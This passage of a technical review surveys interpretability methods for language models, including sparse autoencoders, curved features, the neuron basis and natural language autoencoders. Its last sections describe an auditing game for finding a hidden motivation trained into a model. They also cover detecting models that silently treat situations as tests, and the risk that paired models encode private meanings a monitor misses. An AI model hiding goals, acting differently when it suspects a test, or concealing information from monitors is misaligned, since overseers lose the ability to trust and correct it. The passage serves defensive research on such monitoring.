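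Activations for uncertain prompts do not fall in the gaps between days either. The test prompts, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", varied in how strongly they favoured each day. As the prompts became less certain, the activation stayed in one day's direction but moved towards the centre, ending 21–27% closer when the two days were equally likely. This may be because, in a plane, the average of the arrows for Monday and Wednesday points at Tuesday, so a model that represented uncertainty by averaging the two days' arrows would sometimes name the wrong day.

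These results make the weekday feature look much better suited to an SAE. If each day is a direction whose strength reflects how certain the model is, seven atoms describe the feature well, and the error of 0.064 in the table does not apply because no points lie between the days. However, the seven directions overlap heavily, with a cosine of about 0.62 between neighbours.

The conclusion is strongest for weekdays, which have only seven values. Gupta and colleagues leave continuous properties such as colour to future work. They also acknowledge that part of the staircase comes from the scores for the weekday names, and that nobody fully understands why some regions are less sensitive than others.

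### Does the direction stay fixed?

The same study provides a test of the other two parts of the axis assumption. Gupta and colleagues took excerpts of web text that ended in a weekday and measured the activation for that final word. Activations for the same day typically lay 0.65 times the ring's radius from their average. Neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart, so the clusters overlapped.

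They then replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six days and subtracted the average of the seven activations. This removes a context's effect completely if the context adds the same vector for every day. The scatter fell to 0.23 radii, a drop of about 87% in variance. If the context had affected each day independently, subtracting the average would have removed only about 14%.

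The context's contribution therefore mostly adds to the day's, and the seven days keep their orientation across contexts. Contexts also stretch or shrink the ring somewhat, which changes a day's strength but not its direction. This is good evidence for additivity and fixed directions, but it covers only one family of words and the two dimensions where the ring is clearest.

Directions can still change from one layer to the next. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that twist the curve for character counts, which lets the model estimate how much room is left on the line. This is consistent with the assumption within a layer, but a dictionary from one layer may fail to describe the same feature in another.

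### Several features on one direction

A circular feature takes two numbers to represent, but one number can also hold several features. In 2024, Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks to repeat a sequence after reading it one token at a time into a fixed-size memory. The smallest networks distinguished positions in the sequence by magnitude, while larger ones used separate directions.

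A network could store the digits 3, 5 and 2 on a single direction by scaling them by 1, 0.1 and 0.01, as in a decimal number, for a total strength of 3.52. The contributions add along a fixed direction, but ICA, NMF or an SAE would find one atom with a strength of 3.52 and no sign that it contains three separate facts. The uniqueness theorems for ICA and sparse coding do not apply here, because they require that no two features share a direction.

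A ReLU latent can't detect the second digit either. A second digit of 5 means a strength between 0.5 and 0.6, or between 1.5 and 1.6, and so on, but the latent fires on every strength above a single threshold. To read the digits, a network has to identify the largest contribution, subtract it and repeat with the remainder. Features stored this way are called onion features because they are removed layer by layer.

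Researchers do not know whether large language models store anything this way. The larger recurrent networks suggest that doing so is less useful when a model has enough dimensions.

### What each encoder presupposes

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) cites onion features and circles as reasons to look more closely at an SAE's encoder. The encoder determines the region of activation space in which a latent fires. A latent can match a concept cleanly only if that concept's activations fill a region of the same shape.

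A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so these encoders assume that a flat boundary can separate each concept from all the others. TopK latents compete with one another, which makes their active regions wedge-shaped, so TopK assumes that concepts differ in angle. Because k is fixed, TopK also assumes that all concepts need the same number of dimensions.

Suppose three concepts lie in the same direction from the origin, at distances of 1, 2 and 3. A ReLU latent with a threshold of 2.5 isolates the farthest. No threshold isolates the middle one, because any latent that fires at 2 and not at 1 also fires at 3. A TopK autoencoder has trouble isolating any of the three, because they differ only in distance.

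Hindupur and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders on clusters of points in two dimensions. ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders reached an F1 score of 1 on a cluster far from the origin but never more than about 0.5 on a cluster closer to it. TopK did rather poorly on both. Their own design, SpaDE, whose latents respond to distance from a stored point, scored 1 on both.

A second test used five clusters in a 128-dimensional space. The clusters occupied 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK's error on a cluster fell below 20% only when k was larger than the number of dimensions the cluster occupied. The other designs could use more latents for the more complex clusters, and their error stayed below 20% on nearly all of them.

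These tests show that the choice of encoder affects which concepts an SAE can isolate, but this matters less often for language models than the tests suggest. Each point belonged to exactly one cluster, and the clusters differed by distance, as SpaDE assumes. In a language model, many features are present at once, and their sum can be far from any stored point. Hindupur and colleagues say they restricted the study to mutually exclusive concepts, and they do not claim that SpaDE is the best design in general.

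Circles are also less of a problem for ReLU latents than the paper suggests. A straight line can cut any arc from a circle, so a latent can isolate one day of the week if the radius is constant. This is harder when the radius varies. On a circle of radius 1, a latent with a threshold of 0.8 fires within 37 degrees of its own direction. At radius 2 it fires within 66 degrees, which includes the neighbouring days, and at radius 0.7 it does not fire at all. But Engels and colleagues found that the radius of their circles has its own direction in GPT-2, so the shape is a cone. An encoder can subtract 0.8 times the value along that direction instead of a fixed threshold, which makes the latent fire within 37 degrees at every radius.

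### Which latents belong together?

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) examined how SAEs divide up curved features in practice. They call a curved feature a manifold and distinguish two ways to represent one. In capture, a small fixed group of atoms spans the whole curve and is active everywhere on it, like the four atoms in the circle example. In tiling, each atom covers one stretch of the curve.

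Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs of five designs on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and kept only those with an explained variance above 0.85. For each feature, they added the most useful latents one at a time and measured how much of the feature's curve the group could reconstruct. Reconstruction levelled off only when the group had many more latents than the number of dimensions the curve occupies. Some excess is unavoidable because latent activations can't be negative, so reaching every direction in a plane takes at least three latents. The SAEs used far more than this minimum, and many of the latents partly duplicated one another, which Bhalla and colleagues call dilution.

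A single latent from such a group can be misleading. Most SAEs represented years with some latents for the last digit, each firing on every tenth year, and others for the decade. A label such as "years ending in 7" would be accurate but would not show that the model places the years along a curve.

Engels and colleagues grouped atoms by the cosine between them. With 12 atoms in the circle example, neighbours have a cosine of 0.87, so a chain of similar atoms runs all the way round. With four atoms, neighbours have a cosine of 0, so the method would not group them. If the cutoff is 0.5, linking the whole circle takes at least six atoms. The method therefore works best on features that the SAE has split most finely.

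Bhalla and colleagues compared the cosine with measures based on when latents fire. One of these uses the Ising model from physics, which gives each pair of latents a coupling that is positive if they tend to fire together and negative if they tend to exclude each other, after accounting for all the other latents. Negative couplings are also informative, because two latents that cover different parts of a circle rarely fire on the same token. On latents for colours, days and temperatures, the couplings clearly separated the three groups, as did a simpler measure of how often one latent fires when another does, but the cosine did not.

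That comparison was small, and using only the top three latents for each feature may have put the cosine at a disadvantage. If those three cover different parts of a ring, they can be 120 degrees apart, with a cosine of −0.5, even when a chain of other latents connects them. The team also applied the couplings to a whole SAE without labels and found groups for temperature, colour and political bias, as well as a new one that seems to represent imprecision in scientific measurements. They describe the approach as a workaround, since latents that respond to several things blur the groups.

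A cluster of atoms with high cosines is not enough to show that a feature is curved. Peng and colleagues argue that SAE atoms often cluster because each contains some of the same general feature, as "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat" both contain "pet". In their SAEs, the median cosine between latents for words beginning with "a" was 0.144 with 32,768 latents and 0.008 with 131,072. The larger SAE also had twice as many active latents per input, so size may not be the only reason for the difference.

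Bhalla and colleagues suggest that curved features explain several known weaknesses of SAEs, including why different training runs produce different atoms. This explanation does not work well for a simple circle. If two SAEs each place 12 evenly spaced atoms on the circle, every atom in one is within 15 degrees of an atom in the other, a cosine of at least 0.97. Even with four atoms each, the cosine is at least 0.71, just above the 0.7 that Paulo and Belrose required for a match. Curves that wind through more dimensions could cause more mismatches. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat geometry as one possible reason for a failed search, alongside the sparsity rule, the training data and the encoder.

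### Rebuilding a curve from single latents

Peng and colleagues, whose recovery principle assumes that every feature has one fixed direction, reply that curves are compatible with their theory. They used an SAE with 131,072 latents, trained on the output of a Google embedding model. They gave the embedding model all 366 dates, from "January 1" to "December 31", and kept only the strengths of 12 latents related to months. PCA on these 12 numbers revealed a structure like the one in the original embeddings. PCA on eight colour latents gave a similar result for 374 colours, given to the model as numerical web colour codes.

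The calculation uses only how strongly each latent fires, so the curve must come from overlap in the latents' activity, not from similarity between the atoms' directions. If each month latent fired only in its own month and equally strongly, all the months would be equally far apart, and PCA would arrange them in an arbitrary order. The correct order appears only if latents for neighbouring months are sometimes active on the same dates.

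This shows convincingly that a set of one-dimensional latents can encode a curved feature. Each colour latent also seems meaningful on its own, since it responds to its colour in ordinary text and in paintings as well as in the codes. But the researchers already knew that months and colours form cycles, and they chose the latents and the range of colours by inspecting the data, so the example does not show that the SAE reveals the curve. Someone who did not know about the cycle would have had to pick the right 12 latents from 131,072.

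The example also doesn't show whether the model has 12 overlapping month features or a single feature with a position on a circle, because both would produce the same picture. Interventions like those of Gupta and colleagues could help to decide. The circle would be the better description if a position between two months has its own effect on the model's output, such as a prediction of a date near the end of the month. If the output jumps from one month to the next, as it did for weekdays, 12 separate latents would be better.

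## Alternatives to a learned list of directions

An SAE can encode a circle accurately without showing which latents belong to the circle. Some researchers therefore want methods that return something other than a list of separate directions. Their proposals range from modifying the SAE slightly to abandoning learned directions.

### Subspaces as units

The smallest change is to let the method return a plane or a larger subspace as a single feature. This drops the second part of the axis assumption, that each feature has one strength. It keeps the other two parts, that contributions add up and that each subspace has the same orientation on every input.

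One way to learn subspaces is to divide the atoms into blocks and penalise each block as a whole. If D₁ contains the atoms of the first block and s₁ lists their strengths, the loss is

‖x − D₁s₁ − D₂s₂ − …‖² + λ(‖s₁‖ + ‖s₂‖ + …)

where the strengths can be negative. Every point on a circle of radius 1 is equally far from the centre, so a block of two perpendicular atoms represents the whole circle at a constant cost of 1, and the penalty no longer favours many atoms over a few shared ones.

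The block penalty can also merge unrelated features. When two features occur together at strength 1, the penalty is 2 if they are in separate blocks but only 1.41 if they share a block. This is the same incentive as in absorption. A two-dimensional block is therefore not evidence of a two-dimensional feature, and the researcher still needs a test for independence like that of Engels and colleagues. The researcher also has to choose the block size in advance.

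Clustering the latents of an ordinary SAE after training avoids that choice, but the quality of the atoms limits the quality of the clusters. The best result so far is the weekday circle in Mistral 7B, where Engels and colleagues used a plane built from SAE atoms to change the model's answers.

However, interventions on subspaces can mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample by Makelov and colleagues. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation tracks a concept but has no effect on the output, while the second affects the output but is normally zero. Two inputs give the activations (1, 0) and (−1, 0). A researcher takes the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71) and replaces the first input's projection onto it with the second's. This gives (0, −1), which changes the output because the second coordinate is no longer zero, even though the network never used that coordinate for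 this concept. A larger subspace can contain more of these normally inactive directions.

### Learning from differences

Sparse shift autoencoders keep all three parts of the axis assumption but train on the difference between the activations of two texts instead of on single activations (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2026, *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*). They don't need labels for which concepts changed between the texts. One of the paper's examples pairs "pretty pink round matte frame" with "ugly grey round metallic frame". The concepts that change are the opening adjective, the colour and the texture, while the shape and the object stay the same.

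If an activation is a linear function of its concepts, z = Ac, then the difference between two activations is

z′ − z = A(c′ − c)

and every concept with the same value in both texts cancels out. The autoencoder encodes this difference as a short list of concept changes and rebuilds it from one atom per change. Its encoder has no ReLU, because a concept can increase or decrease.

The cancellation makes identifiability easier to prove. A language model may represent far more concepts than it has dimensions, but the proof only requires the concepts that vary within pairs to have linearly independent atoms. The number of these varying concepts can't exceed the number of dimensions, whereas in ICA the same limit applies to every concept the model represents. Joshi and colleagues consider this requirement feasible because activations typically have around a thousand dimensions or more.

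Two further conditions restrict the pairs:

1. For each varying concept, the pairs in which it stays fixed must between them include changes in all the other varying concepts.
2. The sizes of the changes must vary continuously, so that concepts which change together do not always do so in the same proportion.

With three concepts, the first condition holds even if two of them change in every pair, as long as all three two-concept combinations occur. When both conditions hold and training limits the average number of non-zero changes to the true average, the solution is unique apart from order and scale. The cat and car example shows why. If only the cat strength changes, by 2, the correct dictionary needs one non-zero entry, but a dictionary of "cat plus car" and "cat minus car" needs two, each with a strength of 1.

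The second condition matters for features in a hierarchy. We again use the features "punctuation mark" and "comma" as an example, with perpendicular directions d_P and d_C and strengths of exactly 1. The table shows how many non-zero entries each of three dictionaries needs to represent the difference between two tokens.

| Pair of tokens | d_P and d_C | d_P and d_P + d_C | d_C and d_P + d_C |
|---|---|---|---|
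| A full stop and a word | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| A comma and a full stop | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| A comma and a word | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Each dictionary needs two entries for one kind of pair, so the sparsest dictionary is the one for which that kind is rarest. The correct dictionary is the sparsest only if pairs of a comma and a word are the least common. If the two strengths varied independently, every dictionary would need two entries in the last row, and the correct one would always be the sparsest. When properties are simply present or absent, pairing texts therefore gives the researcher some control over absorption through the choice of pairs, but does not remove it.

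Joshi and colleagues tested the method on several language data sets and models. In many settings it predicted the activation after a concept changes better than SAEs and steering methods that use labels. The training uses an L1 limit where the theorem uses a count, and nobody knows the true average number of changes in real text.

The method would fail on a circular feature, because it assumes that a given change always points in the same direction. On an evenly spaced ring of weekdays, the step from Monday to Tuesday and the step from Thursday to Friday point in directions 154 degrees apart, so no single atom could represent "one day later".

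### Decomposing the weights

Activations depend on the text as well as on the network, which may be why SAEs found interpretable latents in random transformers. In 2025, Dan Braun and colleagues proposed decomposing the network's weights instead. They look for components that add up to the original weights, with each component as simple as possible and only a few needed on any one input. This method makes no assumption about the shape of the activations. A component can in principle carry out an operation on a whole plane, such as rotating a circle.

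The three arrows from the superposition example show how it works. Put them side by side in a matrix W, and consider a network that compresses three features into two dimensions and then reads them back:

h = Wx, output = ReLU(Wᵀh)

We can split W into three components, each of which keeps one column and sets the others to zero. For an input with only feature 1, the full network's readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the output is (1, 0, 0). If we delete the components for features 2 and 3, the readings become 1, 0 and 0, and the output is the same. If we delete the first component instead, the output is zero, so the network needs only the first component for this input.

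When features 1 and 2 are both present, the full network outputs (0.5, 0.5, 0). Keeping the first two components reproduces this output exactly, including the incorrect strengths. The aim is to explain what the network computes, even where that is wrong.

Splitting W by neuron gives two components instead of three, but uses more of them per input. Feature 1 needs only the first neuron, but features 2 and 3 need both. If each feature appears alone equally often, the split by neuron uses an average of 1.67 components per input, while the split by feature uses one. A search for components that are rarely needed therefore favours the features, even though there are more of them than dimensions.

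Braun and colleagues recovered such components in toy networks whose mechanisms they knew, but their method needed a lot of compute and was sensitive to its settings. Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues addressed this later in 2025 with a version that splits each weight matrix into simpler pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes another. It trains by randomly removing the pieces it predicts to be unimportant and checking that the output stays the same. If a mechanism needs several of these pieces, they still have to be grouped together.

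### The network's own dictionary

A neuron in an MLP layer also reads from the network and writes back to it, and it needs no fitting. In many current language models, each neuron takes two readings of its input. The first passes through a smooth version of a ReLU and acts as a gate. The neuron multiplies this by the second reading to get its activation a, which can have either sign, and then adds a times a fixed vector w to the residual stream. The layer's total contribution is

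a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + …

An MLP layer's output has the same form as X = DS. The atoms are the neurons' output vectors, the code is their activations, and the error is zero. An MLP layer in Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons and writes to 4,096 dimensions, so this dictionary is overcomplete. All three parts of the axis assumption hold by construction for the layer's output. Researchers disagree about whether each atom has a meaning that a person can state.

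In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from October 2026, Nick Cammarata argues that it usually does. Cammarata helped write *Zoom In* and the OpenAI study that introduced automated interpretability scores, so the essay partly reassesses Cammarata's own earlier evidence. That evidence was discouraging, since only about 1.7% of GPT-2's neurons in the OpenAI study counted as interpretable even by the most generous measure.

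The essay's main experiment is on InceptionV1, the image classifier with the neuron for cat faces and car fronts. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata trained versions of the same size on the same data, but with later improvements in architecture, and 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Across a 300-fold range of sizes, smaller versions had broader neurons, such as one for all cars where a larger network had several for different kinds, but they did not combine unrelated things.

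This is good evidence that a shortage of neurons did not force InceptionV1 to mix its concepts, since the improved network did not have more neurons. It is weaker evidence about why the original network mixed them. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that principal components explained the image classifier AlexNet more completely than its neurons did, and were easier to understand. However, AlexNet is older than InceptionV1 and may have similar faults.

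Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron poles (a pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative) have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. These figures come from preliminary audits, and Cammarata stresses that they depend on how far one looks into weak activations and on what counts as one thing.

On this account, much of the remaining polysemanticity comes from "recursive generalization". One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The idea can explain too much if researchers apply it only after the fact, because a few steps of association can connect almost any two meanings. A better test is to observe the order in which a neuron acquires its meanings during training, as Cammarata did.

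### How many neurons does a token need?

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLP blocks, called experts. When they kept only the strongest 7.8% of the neuron activations in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero, the prediction loss rose by 2.9%. If the original loss was 2, for example, the typical probability of the correct next token would fall from 13.5% to 12.8%.

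They then traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron and which later ones used its output, and grouped these connections into modes. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. Grouping connections differs from reading the passages where a neuron fires, because two passages that look unrelated can involve the same computation.

AI agents also wrote a description of each neuron, which the researchers tested in three ways. A language model used the descriptions to tell passages where the neuron fired from random text, with 95% accuracy. The researchers then removed a neuron and substituted the activity its description predicted. Counting only strong activations, this repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. Text written from the descriptions also made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

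The last two tests are more convincing. Random text is an easy contrast, because even a vague description such as "sport" would rule most of it out. A test's difficulty also depends on which texts the researchers sample. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) suggests repeating the experiments in unfamiliar situations, where explanations matter most, such as gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that a model has to learn from its prompt.

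The sparsity result is less impressive than it first appears because Qwen3.6 also has a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) calculates that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons when the shared expert's neurons are included. If all the neurons are ranked together, keeping 12% gives the same rise in loss.

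inneratom-ai ran the same test on 23 open models, always allowing a 2.9% rise. The table covers the families without experts.

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Larger models need more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. In Gemma 3, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5%. The largest Gemma 3 needs about 4,600 neurons per layer for each token, averaged over its 62 layers, whereas SAEBench recommends comparing SAEs at an L0 of 20 to 200. These numbers are not measured at the same accuracy, so a fair comparison would put an SAE reconstruction into every layer at once and hold the rise in loss to 2.9%.

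*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless concludes that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAEs. Its method uses gradients to trace circuits, the sets of components responsible for a particular behaviour. A circuit can be small even if predicting ordinary text takes thousands of neurons per layer, because any one prediction draws on many circuits.

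### What a neuron adds

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap study polysemanticity by looking at what each neuron contributes to the model's output, as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on a question about a password-cracking program and on another about a Gospel author. The questions are unrelated, but the answers are John the Ripper and John, and the neuron contributes "John" to the output in both cases. An automated description of when the neuron fires does not mention the name.

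Researchers used the Jacobian lens to interpret neurons' output vectors. The lens estimates which concepts an intermediate vector represents from its average effect on later computation. They then tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, and its output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

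The 1% figure is relevant to superposition because a neuron's output vector is fixed, so a neuron that represented both cats and cars should add something of both whenever it fired. But superposition can also spread a concept thinly over many neurons, and the lens may miss a small contribution beside a large one. Anthropic researchers also found that noisy token positions can corrupt the average the lens relies on.

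In Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), neurons were usually better at detecting harmful text than a search for keywords or similar passages, but classifiers trained on labels tended to do better than neurons. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods. Neurons need no training, so they take little compute to use as a baseline, but most comparisons of SAEs, ICA and NMF have left them out or tested them only in older models.

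### Where superposition could remain

The neuron studies challenge superposition among neurons, but the case for superposition is stronger in the residual stream. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons across 32 layers, and they all write to the same 4,096 dimensions, which is 112 neurons per dimension. If only one neuron in 50 adds a concept that no other neuron adds, the residual stream has to hold about 9,200 concepts, more than twice its number of dimensions, unless later layers erase many of them. Superposition in the residual stream is therefore harder to avoid if the neurons are more distinct and readable.

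Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, also expects superposition in the residual stream but not among MLP neurons. The paper argues that superposition is much more necessary in the residual stream, and that having it everywhere would cause too much interference. Correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. Linsefors also points out that VPD, a later method for decomposing weights, found fewer live components in the MLP layers than there were neurons. This is some evidence for the view, but a method designed to find few components may undercount them.

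None of this rules out superposition among neurons. Elhage and colleagues' toy networks learned superposition whenever features were sparse enough, and features in language are sparse. The weak activations that Tigges and colleagues removed also had some effect on predictions. Under superposition, these activations would carry part of the information, in small contributions from many neurons. But weak activations could also extend a neuron's main meaning. For instance, Cammarata found that a neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to steam engines and other voyages.

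If Linsefors is right, the neuron basis could replace SAEs for studying MLP layers but not the residual stream, which has no neuron basis. Most of the SAEs discussed earlier were trained on the residual stream.

### Describing an activation in words

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) encode each activation as a passage of text (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). They have no atoms or strengths, and they do not assume that features correspond to axes.

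An NLA uses two modified copies of the language model under study. The verbaliser writes a description of an activation, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Reinforcement learning trains both to make the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original. A description can mention a circle, a plan or a relation between two people as easily as a single property, and the reader doesn't have to label thousands of latents first.

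Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs on three Claude models, and the NLAs' descriptions became more informative as training went on. For instance, they included a user's occupation when the model could infer it from the conversation. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet, the description already mentioned "rabbit" as a possible rhyme.

In the most demanding evaluation, an auditing game, an automated auditor had to find a hidden motivation that researchers had trained into a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. The motivation led to dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. The auditor had no access to the training data that caused the motivation. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the auditor succeeded only 12–15% of the time with an NLA. Without one, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even when it had other interpretability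 tools, including SAEs.

Anthropic also used NLAs to look for signs that a model treats a situation as a test without mentioning this in its output. The descriptions contained such signs in 16% of cases in a test of destructive coding, on 26% of the problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. These percentages are reliable only if the NLA's descriptions are accurate. The verbaliser is a language model and might connect benchmark-like text with testing even where the original model did not use that connection. Anthropic therefore checked its main case studies with other methods.

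Text descriptions can mislead because training rewards accurate reconstruction, not true statements. One description claimed that the context contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which it did not. An invented quotation can still help the reconstructor if it conveys the right topic or style. A reader can catch this error by checking the original text, but can't check a claim about the model's reasoning that way. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across descriptions and gives less weight to individual claims.

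The wording could also carry information that readers do not notice. A description runs to hundreds of tokens, and 200 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 could hold up to 3,300 bits, more than twice the 1,405 bits that Ayonrinde and colleagues counted for their SAE on GPT-2. Ordinary prose uses much less than this maximum, but nothing in the training objective prevents the two models from learning a private meaning for a phrase. One way to test for this would be to paraphrase the description and see whether the reconstruction gets worse.

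NLAs are also expensive. Generating hundreds of tokens for every activation makes it impractical to describe every token of a long transcript.

Anthropic's interpretability team has also shifted its priorities away from decomposition. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that the team's main aim used to be a full account of a network's mechanisms, built by decomposing the network into interpretable components. In the year before the update appeared in December 2026, the team turned to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on monitoring models for unstated misalignment (aims that conflict with their developers') and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so their output reveals less. Lindsey argues that this makes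 it more urgent to improve and deploy methods that monitor activations directly.
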